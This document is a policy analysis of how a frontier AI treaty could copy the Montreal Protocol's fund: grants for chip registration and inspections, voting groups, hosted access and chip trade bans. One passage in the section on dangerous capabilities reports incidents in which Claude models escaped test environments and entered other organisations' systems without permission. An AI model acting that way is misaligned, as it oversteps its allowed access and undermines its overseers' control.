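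## Which parts could be written into a frontier AI agreement

A frontier AI agreement could include a fund, a voting rule, a pricing method, a payment schedule and a trade ban, since negotiators can create all five by agreeing on a text. Some would work less well than they did for CFCs. The drafters would first have to decide what members would receive. The Multilateral Fund mostly paid for new factory equipment and plant closures. An AI agreement could offer money, compute (the processing power used to train and run models), access to advanced models, or tools for safety and security.

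### What members would receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes sharing the inputs to AI, such as chips, data and skilled staff, from sharing the use of finished models or the profits they earn. Sharing some AI tools, such as those that defend computer networks or detect disease outbreaks, would also protect the giver. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, because a collision in orbit could damage anyone's satellites. Security tools might be easy to agree on for the same reason, although attackers can also use tools that find software flaws.

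*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would offer members access to AI chips instead of money. Scher and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Members would stop the largest training runs, register their AI chips and admit inspectors. In return, they could keep making, buying and using chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty could not buy them.

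*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a wider bargain, led by the United States and its allies and open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep risky systems from outsiders, and the countries that gained most from AI would compensate the rest. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least prepared countries acquire basic skills, data and computing power.

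| Proposal | What members or recipients get | What they must do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Permission to hold and buy AI chips | Limit training, register chips, admit inspectors | The United States and China at first, for running costs only |
| O'Keefe | A choice of model access, help adapting models, computing capacity, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and deny it to outsiders | Countries that gain most from AI, on no set scale |
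| United Nations | Grants, and computing power or training in kind | Meet targets for building AI capacity | Voluntary donors |

O'Keefe's bargain is the closest to the Multilateral Fund because it compensates states for the burden of the rules, but it has no budget or price list. The permission in the Scher draft would cost the two leading powers no money. It would matter to a country that wants a large data centre, but much less to one with hardly any chips and no plans to buy them. Most countries can already buy at least some AI chips, so their governments might also see the offer as a threat to take that access away. The United Nations fund would pay countries without requiring any restraint from them.

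### Money pledged so far

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for the Global Fund at a summit in New Delhi, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. But the figure was a target, and the previous year's proposal listed no pledges and relied on voluntary contributions, the arrangement that left the Adaptation Fund short of money.

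Larger sums have been announced with little money committed. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, but the Secretary-General's report warned that several recent announcements had not clearly identified where the money would come from. Dennis and colleagues cite a more definite promise of $100 million, which an American-led partnership made in 2024 for training and access to AI in developing countries. The United States alone owed the Multilateral Fund more than that for 2024 to 2026. No fund yet exists to reward restraint on frontier AI.

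The report also suggests that technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, it would take $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. The proposal is based on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But countries such as France require airlines to collect that charge, while technology companies could stop donating at any time.

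### A fund and a secretariat

An AI fund would be fairly easy to set up. The United Nations already runs a pooled fund for technology projects, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026). The staff of an AI fund could review requests for data-centre equipment much as the Multilateral Fund's secretariat reviews factory conversions.

They would also handle far more sensitive information. A proposal to monitor a data centre might show where it is, how its chips connect and which ministry uses it, whereas a proposal to convert a refrigerator factory reveals little that an enemy could use. One solution is to keep the fund's accountants apart from the inspectors, so that the accountants see only invoices and a certificate that the equipment works.

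An AI fund would have to revise its rules much faster. The Executive Committee took eight years to write its HFC guidelines, and an AI price list that took that long would be useless. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change some limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A fund could use a similar procedure for prices, since a wrong temporary price would do less harm than a wrong temporary limit.

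Drafters could also protect recipients from a donor that stops paying. The Secretary-General's report describes how donors to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges, so Gavi gets the money early and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If an AI fund did the same and a donor later defaulted, recipients would already have the money from the bonds, although investors might refuse to buy more.

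### What it would cost to register chips and admit inspectors

The Multilateral Fund's method of pricing incremental cost would suit much verification work. The registration rules in the Scher draft cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A middle-income country that accepted these rules would have to submit its first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, keep its clusters at declared sites and let inspectors in.

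This hypothetical country has chips equivalent to 20,000 H100s, in five large data centres and 40 small clusters. Foreign companies own two of the data centres. The figures below cover the first three years.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National chip office: 12 staff at $60,000 a year | $2,160,000 |
| First inventory of chips | $800,000 |
| Ten updates to the register at $20,000 each | $200,000 |
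| Cameras, seals and power meters: five sites at $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Escorts, offices and interpreters for inspectors: five sites at $150,000 a year | $2,250,000 |
| Moving 40 small clusters to declared sites at $25,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| Savings on existing data-centre inspections | − $110,000 |
| Incremental cost | $8,300,000 |
| Deduction for equipment and inspections at the two foreign-owned sites | − $1,700,000 |
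| Grant | $6,600,000 |

An auditor could check each line against a payroll or an invoice. The incremental cost is about 1.3 per cent of the $625 million that 20,000 chips would have cost at the 2025 price. Giving 100 countries $6.6 million each, far more than most would need, would cost $660 million over three years, slightly less than the Multilateral Fund's new budget.

After estimating the costs for several such countries, the secretariat could set a maximum grant per site or per chip. It would also need a minimum grant, as the Multilateral Fund has for its smallest users. A country with only 200 chips could manage with a smaller office, but even two officials would cost $1,800 a chip over three years, compared with $108 a chip for the twelve officials in the example.

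These costs would also continue, unlike the cost of closing a CFC plant. The country would still have to pay about $4.65 million every three years for its office, register updates and inspections. If an AI fund covered them only for a limited period, as the Multilateral Fund does, a poor country might let its register lapse when the money ran out.

### What the country gives up by not training a model

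Suppose the same country had planned to train its own model, just above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could do it in about two years, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost only about $700,000. A run a hundred times larger would cost $70 million.

Those sums are what the country saves by not training the model. It also gives up whatever the model would have been worth, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose officials think there is a 90 per cent chance that the model would earn nothing, a 9 per cent chance that it would be worth $100 million and a 1 per cent chance that it would create an industry worth $50 billion. Its expected value is then $509 million. If the chance of the best outcome is only 0.1 per cent, the expected value falls to about $59 million.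 No committee could settle which figure was right, and the country would have an incentive to argue for the higher one.

The Multilateral Fund avoided this problem because a converted factory went on making refrigerators, so the Fund paid the difference in cost between two ways of making the same product. A country that cancels a model may have no comparable product afterwards. A country could also announce an ambitious national model just to be paid for cancelling it. A cut-off date like the Fund's would not prevent this, because the date of a plan doesn't show whether the government meant to carry it out.

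An agreement could instead pay for access to someone else's model. The secretariat could estimate how much the country's schools, companies and ministries would have used their own model, then buy that amount from a supplier. An auditor could check the price, but the country would still lose the skills its engineers would have gained, any military use of the model, and control over it. Dennis and colleagues call the wider aim technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and govern technology according to its own needs. A government that cares most about this may want more money than any donor would pay, or may refuse any offer.

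### Payment against verified steps

The $6.6 million grant could arrive in stages. The country might get $1.32 million on joining, to open its chip office, and $1.98 million once inspectors had checked its first register. Another $1.98 million could follow when the cameras and meters worked, and the last $1.32 million after a year of satisfactory inspections.

The Secretary-General's report also recommends payment by results, citing the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. For AI, the results would include national strategies, trained staff and working computers. Many countries would have to start with these, since 59 per cent of United Nations members had no national AI strategy in 2024. But a country could meet those targets while a company trained a dangerous model at an unregistered site. For an AI agreement to pay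 for restraint, at least some payments would have to depend on inspections.

Inspectors would have a harder job than those who watched a CFC plant close, because a data centre can switch from running an old model to training a new one without a visitor noticing. Scher and colleagues would therefore measure power and network traffic, have some of the declared work rerun to check the result, and in some cases limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model did.

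Hidden chips pose the same problem as the unregistered Chinese workshops that used CFC-11. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. Their draft allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but only if every member of the governing council agrees. Because the first members are the United States and China, either could block an inspection on its own territory.

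Withholding money would be a weak penalty for a serious breach. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military or commercial advantage would give up its last $1.32 million. The grant can pay for a country's cooperation with inspectors, but the agreement would need stronger measures against deliberate cheating. The Scher draft goes as far as sabotage and military strikes, and that could deter some governments from joining.

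### Who would vote

A double-majority rule would need two clear groups of countries. Scher and colleagues would give votes only to the United States and China, at least initially, so they don't have to define such groups. The two would govern by consensus and could later admit others to the council. A third country would have good reason to want a vote, because it would have to show its code and data to inspectors and get written approval from both powers before training a medium-sized model.

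Suppose the United States and China make up the frontier group and every other country is in the second group. A majority of a two-member group is both members, so copying the Fund's equal seats, with two for each group, would give all four members a veto. If the second group had seven seats instead, a decision would need both frontier states and four of the other seven members.

A larger frontier group would remove those vetoes, but that might be worse. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to build frontier models. If those three countries joined the United States and China in the frontier group, and five other countries formed the second group, a decision would need seven of the ten votes, including at least three from each group. The United States, Canada and France could then overrule China with the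 support of four countries from the second group. China would probably not accept that, and the United States would object just as strongly to a frontier group in which China had more allies.

Drafters could divide members into donors and recipients, but China might dispute which group it belongs in. As an Article 5 country, it pays nothing into the Multilateral Fund, yet poorer countries would expect one of the two leading AI powers to contribute. According to Dennis and colleagues, China has made "shared benefits" a principle of its AI governance initiative. Other governments could cite that principle when pressing China to pay, but it does not commit China to a share of any budget.

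An agreement would also need a measurable test like the Protocol's 0.3 kilograms per person. The Secretary-General's report sorts countries into five levels of AI maturity. These levels help in choosing what aid to give but are too vague to decide which voting group each country belongs to. Counting chips would be more precise, but a count by territory would class a small country as a major AI power if it hosted a huge data centre that a foreign company owned and used. A count by the owner's nationality would avoid this but require inspectors to trace who really controlled each company.

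Separating decisions about money from decisions about safety might be easier. Recipients and donors could have equal seats on a committee that approved grants, while the frontier states kept their vetoes over training limits. O'Keefe thinks recipients should take the lead in defining the benefits they want, and such a committee would let them do so. Recipients would have less power than developing countries have under the Protocol, where developing countries can also block earlier deadlines.

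### Cash, chips and hosted access

A country can keep what it bought with a grant even if the donor never pays again. With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users reach it over the internet. If a country's tax office depends on such a model, the supplier can stop the office from working by closing its account.

| Benefit | Can the giver take it back? | What happens if the recipient breaks the agreement |
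|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid | Not easily | It keeps the money |
| Delivered chips | Only by removing them or switching them off remotely | It could use them for banned training |
| Hosted access | Yes, almost immediately | It loses the service |
| Published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | No | It keeps the model, as can countries outside the agreement |

O'Keefe wants the benefits that recipients get to be "robust to their defection", because a country that left the agreement could use the chips and model weights it had received to undermine it. Donors would therefore prefer hosted access, but recipients worry about being cut off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could withdraw benefits that a country had planned around, leaving it more dependent than before, or threaten to withdraw them to force political concessions.

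Companies already decide where their models are available. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven United Nations member states, including China, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, advised the United States to support access to useful AI applications partly so that other countries would want less frontier compute of their own. A country offered access could reasonably suspect that the offer was meant to keep it from building an alternative.

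Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a country could lose the use of even the chips it had bought. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and the council might be able to switch chips off remotely. These terms would protect the other members, but a government would hesitate to run its hospitals on chips that Washington or Beijing could disable.

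Some terms in the agreement could reduce the mistrust. Suppliers could promise not to cut off access until an independent panel had found a breach and a notice period had passed. They could also deposit the cash value of a year's service, which the country would receive if the supplier broke that promise. A country with $10 million of annual access would receive $10 million, which it could spend on a competitor's service, provided one was willing to sell. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a more ambitious idea, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop models and distribute them to members. The Collaborative could keep a service running when one government wanted to stop it, but only if that government did not control the chips.

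An AI agreement could safely copy only part of the Protocol's temporary protection for countries that have not received the promised help. A few extra months of CFC production did limited damage, but a few months without inspectors might be long enough to train a dangerous model. The agreement could excuse late paperwork or a missed payment while keeping the inspectors and the training limits in place.

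### Chip controls as a trade ban

Under the Scher draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse sales to non-members. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole governing council, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal, in which states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to be certified themselves.

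A chip ban would need fewer countries to start than the CFC ban did. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines required to produce them. A handful of governments could therefore deny these chips to most countries outside the agreement. The threat of a ban would be weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry and will have less trade to lose as that industry grows.

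Customs officers cannot stop computing power at a border. A company in a country that cannot buy chips may rent them in another country and receive the finished model over the internet. An officer can tell little about how the model was made, just as with a circuit board cleaned with CFCs. But governments can regulate the data centre, where the chips remain.

The United States began doing so on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences to sell such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying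 American-owned customers.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and presented it as a matter of American national security. The Protocol's ban also aimed to prevent evasion through other countries, but it exempted non-members that met the treaty's limits. A Chinese company cannot gain exemption from the American rule by limiting its training runs or admitting inspectors, because the rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters.

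The rule gives host countries no such route either. If two data centres in Malaysia had identical chips, security and customers, an American owner might qualify for the exclusion while a Malaysian owner would need a licence. Malaysia cannot change this by signing a safety agreement. An earlier American rule also sorted countries without regard to any treaty on AI. The Biden administration divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargoes and everyone else, and the Trump administration planned to repeal the rule before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

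A treaty ban could still build on existing controls, since officials already have lists of restricted chips, licensing procedures and investigators. The United States could, for example, waive licences for any data centre in a member country that registered its chips and passed inspections. That would give Malaysia a reason to join. It would also give China access to the chips that the United States is now trying to withhold, so the American government would have to decide that inspections protected it better than limiting China's compute.

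## Which conditions a frontier AI agreement would have to find or create

For most of its history, the Multilateral Fund had four things that treaty drafting alone cannot supply: a cheap way to comply, a replacement for what members gave up, companies that wanted the rules, and a donor that kept paying when its government changed. A frontier AI agreement would start with fewer of these, so its designers would have to look for the rest or try to create them.

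### The bill for inspection and the bill for restraint

The Fund is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, expected to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of that is for data centres and chips, though some is for warehouses and rockets. The table also uses estimates from *The finances of AI* and *Our latest work*, two collections of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

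| Item | Amount ($ billion) | Multiple of the Fund's new money per year |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions to the Fund per year, 2027–2029 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Building one large (one-gigawatt) AI data centre | 38 | about 320 |
| Compute and infrastructure for the developer Anthropic, at its yearly rate in late 2026 | about 40 | about 330 |
| Amazon's capital spending, 2026 | 220 | about 1,800 |
| Capital spending by all five companies, 2026 | up to 828 | about 6,900 |

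At that rate, the five companies spend the equivalent of the Fund's new money for a year in about 76 minutes, and the equivalent of its entire income from 1991 to May 2025 in a little over two days.

How much a member of an AI agreement could claim depends on what it gives up. A country with few chips and no frontier developer would mainly claim the cost of accepting inspectors. If each claimed $6.6 million over three years, the figure for the hypothetical country in the previous section, 100 such countries would need $220 million a year. That is on a similar scale to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, which in the early 2020s included spending about €150 million a year from its regular budget on checking nuclear material in more than 180 countries.

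Under the Fund's scale of contributions, the United States would owe about $48 million of the $220 million. That is affordable, but it is $10 million more than the annual bill the country stopped paying in 2025.

Money would not remove every objection to inspection either. In November 2026 the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed new air-monitoring stations, which would disclose far less than an inspector in a data centre. They discussed data-sharing and liability, among other topics, but could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host the stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

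A state able to build frontier models could claim much more. Suppose a government has paid $38 billion for a data centre and expects a return of 10 per cent a year from training and selling its own models. Under the agreement, it can only rent the centre out to run permitted models, which earns 7 per cent. It therefore loses $1.14 billion a year on this one site, more than nine times the Fund's new contributions. This excludes any military advantage the government hoped for, which has no market price.

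In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a treaty reduced those values by 1 per cent, investors would lose about $34 billion, nearly seven times the Fund's income since 1991.

An agreement could keep its costs low by paying for inspection but not compensation. The United States and China might accept that, because each would get the other's restraint in return. France or the United Arab Emirates would get a worse deal, since it would give up trying to catch up while the two leaders kept what they had already built. Only a handful of states are in that position, but no price per chip would settle their claims. Their terms would probably be decided by political bargaining, as the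 offer of reactors to North Korea was.

### When the capability is the danger

HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 in refrigerators because it cools without the chlorine that destroys ozone. In frontier AI, the useful capability and the dangerous one may be the same. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes AI's power to do good and harm to the same source, its grasp of cognition.

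Developers try to separate the dangerous uses of their models from the useful ones by training models to refuse dangerous requests, checking who is using them and watching for misuse. If this worked well enough, the substitute for a dangerous model would be the same model with better safeguards, and no country would have to give up any useful capability. But developers have had trouble containing their own models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

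Narrow systems come closer to a CFC replacement. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, helps biologists but cannot write software or run a company's computers. Weather models are similarly limited. A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field, for example by designing toxins, so the parties would have to judge such systems use by use, as the Protocol's expert panels did with CFCs.

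| What a state wants AI for | Possible substitute | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, translation, office work | A general model below the limit | Little, if the model is reliable |
| Weather forecasts, protein research | Narrow systems | Help with problems nobody has built a system for |
| Defending computer networks | A model below the limit | Protection against an attacker with a stronger model |
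| Military planning and intelligence | A model below the limit | Parity with a rival that ignores the limit |
| A national AI industry | Published models adapted at home | The skills and income from leading the field |

A refrigerator keeps food just as cold if the neighbours buy a better one, and AI for teaching and translation is much the same. In defence, a model's usefulness depends on what rivals have, so one that was good enough last year may be useless against an opponent with this year's. A state could therefore meet its defence needs with a weaker model only if it believed that its rivals were also keeping to the limit. Good verification would support that belief and so help make a weaker model an adequate substitute, as HFC-134a was for CFCs in refrigerators.

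### Cheap models below the limit

The case for substitutes in AI rests mainly on falling prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests at different dates. They found that it fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For instance, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If a ministry put 100 million questions of that difficulty to a model each year, its annual bill would fall from $30 million to $40,000.

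Estimates of how fast costs fall vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. Costs are also harder to estimate for open-ended work than for exam questions, because someone has to check the result and often try again. Some prices may be low because investors are covering developers' losses. But even if costs fell only threefold a year, most governments could soon afford a fixed level of capability.

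Many users need no more than that. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on a company blog, points out that much work, such as reading every paper on a topic, needs only a good-enough model applied thousands of times. The post is weak evidence about businesses and no evidence about governments, but its point fits routine work in schools, tax offices and clinics.

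Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also address the fear of being cut off. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

If an agreement capped the capability of frontier models but did not restrict publication, open models might reach the cap within a year or so. Criminals could then run them at home and remove the safeguards. The parties would therefore have to set the cap at a level they could tolerate in anyone's hands, which is lower than the level they might allow a few closely watched companies.

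A limit on training compute also weakens as algorithms improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, would produce what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A permitted amount of training could therefore become dangerous without any change to the rule, whereas the refrigerant HFC-134a never became ozone-depleting over time. The parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly or define it by what a model can do.

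### What would show that states accept less

If a government had the money, chips and engineers to train a frontier model, but cancelled its project after being offered secure access to a weaker one, that would be better evidence of willingness to accept restraint than speeches or promises. Speeches in favour of safe AI would prove little, and so would a promise of restraint from a country that could never have built a frontier model. Purchases could also be evidence. If ministries stayed with cheaper, older models for years while stronger ones were on sale, that would suggest they had enough capability, at least for civilian work.

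Countries offered nuclear fuel from abroad have differed on whether to give up making their own. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium as part of an agreement with the United States, and South Korean companies then built it four reactors. The Emirates wanted electricity, which imported fuel could provide. Iran was also offered fuel from abroad at various times but insisted on enriching its own, partly because it did not trust others to supply it. Access to AI would probably satisfy countries like the Emirates, so negotiators would have to worry more about countries that, like Iran, insist on developing their own.

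No government with a serious frontier programme appears to have made such a trade by December 2026. The $828 billion of investment suggests that companies do not expect customers to be content with last year's models. But some of that money will pay for running existing models more widely, so the figure does not measure demand for new capabilities alone.

### Which companies would gain from common limits

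DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it expected American regulation, wanted its foreign rivals to be limited too, and had replacements to sell. AI developers also want their foreign rivals to be limited, but the other two conditions only partly apply to them.

The parallel with AI is weakest on replacement products. A cap on AI would push developers into a commodity business, the kind that controls on CFCs let DuPont leave. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when it first reaches a new level of performance, before competition drives the price down. They found that prices for a newly reached level fall at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. If a cap kept companies from reaching the next level, the leaders would lose the product that earns them this premium.

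Leading AI developers have a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit on capability gains over a fixed cap, while companies further behind should prefer the cap. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index of capability, its rival scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year. Under a cap of 110, the leader reaches the limit in six months and the rival in a year, and from then on they sell equivalent products. Under a speed limit of 10 points a year, the leader is still 10 points ahead after a year, and both have spent less on the race.

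Saving money could matter a good deal. Four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in, and worries about this helped push technology shares down that October. No company can easily stop first, because its rivals might take its customers. A binding limit would let all of them slow down together. It would also avoid the risk of breaking antitrust law, which competitors would face if they privately agreed to hold back their products.

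Other companies could gain from almost any limit. Auditors and security firms would have more work. Cloud companies would lose training business, but they could keep renting out computers to run permitted models. CatalystNeuro expects cheaper AI to raise total spending. Publishers of open-weight models would catch up with the leaders. Chipmakers have more to lose, because a cap on training would cut orders from their biggest customers and a ban on sales to non-members would take away other customers.

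### What developers and chipmakers have said and done

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed and wanted governments to make the slowdown apply to everyone, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a technology commentator's newsletter. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. The leading developers' position resembled DuPont's in 1986, when it endorsed international limits before any government had imposed them.

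Amodei's November essay turned the call into five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The law would set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control, and would govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted talks with China alongside continued export controls on chips. Those controls restrain Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do it little harm, because it does not offer its models in China.

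OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal, under which each developer would adopt "common limits" based partly on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in reply, but listed drawbacks that other measures would have to offset. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

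The companies' conduct has been less restrained than their statements.

| Company | What it has said | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants laws on pace and outside evaluators; rejects a pause | Begun admitting evaluators and published data on its pace, while raising compute spending about fourfold a year |
| OpenAI | Backs a slowdown; its chief scientist proposed common limits | Published its loss figures, launched more autonomous products and sought at least $30 billion |
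| Google DeepMind | Backs a slowdown | Its parent, Alphabet, planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026 |
| xAI | Backs a slowdown | Its parent, SpaceX, planned to invest up to $88 billion in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Opposes a slowdown; says safety earns trust | Signed a voluntary safety accord and sells chips to the companies racing each other |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did research inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A company that wants binding limits does not have to slow down alone, just as DuPont did not have to close its plants before its competitors did. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development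 inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated.

The same assessment shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit with only the companies' cooperation. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and let it publish its main conclusions freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other developers. An international inspectorate would face a stronger form of this objection, because some of its staff would come from rival countries.

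Positions on licensing have also changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the United States Senate in 2023 that an agency should license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That August, the political group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Nvidia has resisted export controls more openly. After the United States restricted Nvidia's sales to China in 2022, the company designed slower chips that fell outside the limits, and in 2025 Huang called the controls a failure.

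An agreement would therefore start with some industry support for common limits but almost none for a fund. None of the leading developers' proposals includes paying other countries to accept limits. Chemical companies at least expected the Multilateral Fund's recipients to buy refrigerants. AI companies could expect similar sales if a fund bought access to their models, which suggests that giving recipients vouchers for any approved model would win more corporate support than paying for inspectors.

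### Whether the United States would keep paying

DuPont also changed its position under an approaching deadline, and AI developers faced no such deadline at the end of 2026. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI). It calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves, while Amodei called it only a start.

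The US government has nevertheless intervened when it saw a security threat. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI then limited the release of a model at the government's request. Companies that have seen this may come to prefer a predictable law, much as American CFC producers preferred a treaty to whatever the EPA might do on its own.

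The framework does less to make the United States a reliable donor. It lets the government see American models without paying anyone, but not Chinese ones. The United States would need spies or an agreement to learn what Chinese developers are training, so it has a strong interest in mutual inspection. But China can pay for its own inspectors' offices, and Congress would be very unlikely to fund them. American money would be useful mainly in other countries where companies might put large data centres, such as Malaysia or Brazil.

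The United States and China have begun talks, but these have not yet covered inspection or funding. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline is a useful beginning because each side wants warning of an accident, but it requires no budget and no concessions from either government.

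The United States has sustained payments abroad out of self-interest before. From 1991 the Nunn–Lugar programme paid former Soviet states to secure and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under presidents of both parties, Congress usually gave it around $400 million a year, about ten times what the United States later owed the Multilateral Fund. The programme had its own line in the defence budget, American contractors did much of the work, and legislators could count the missiles destroyed. Its work inside Russia wound down after Moscow, rather than Washington, declined to renew the agreement in 2012.

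An AI fund could imitate this by asking Congress for a named line in the defence budget to pay for registering chips and monitoring data centres. That would be harder to cancel quietly than the ozone money, which had no line of its own. But while defence committees might pay for cameras at a Brazilian data centre, they would be unlikely to pay for Brazilian schools to use a model. Some governments would also suspect that inspectors paid by the Pentagon were spies. The United States could probably sustain a narrow fund for verification, but a broader one that shared the benefits of AI could be stopped by the same politics that stopped the ozone payments in 2025.

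### Levies and prepaid contributions

A fund could bill companies instead of governments. To raise $220 million a year from the five big spenders, it would need a levy of about 27 cents on every $1,000 they invest. In 2026, Amazon would owe $58 million, Alphabet $54 million, Microsoft $45 million, Meta $39 million and SpaceX $23 million. Meta would owe as much as the United States owed the Multilateral Fund for a year.

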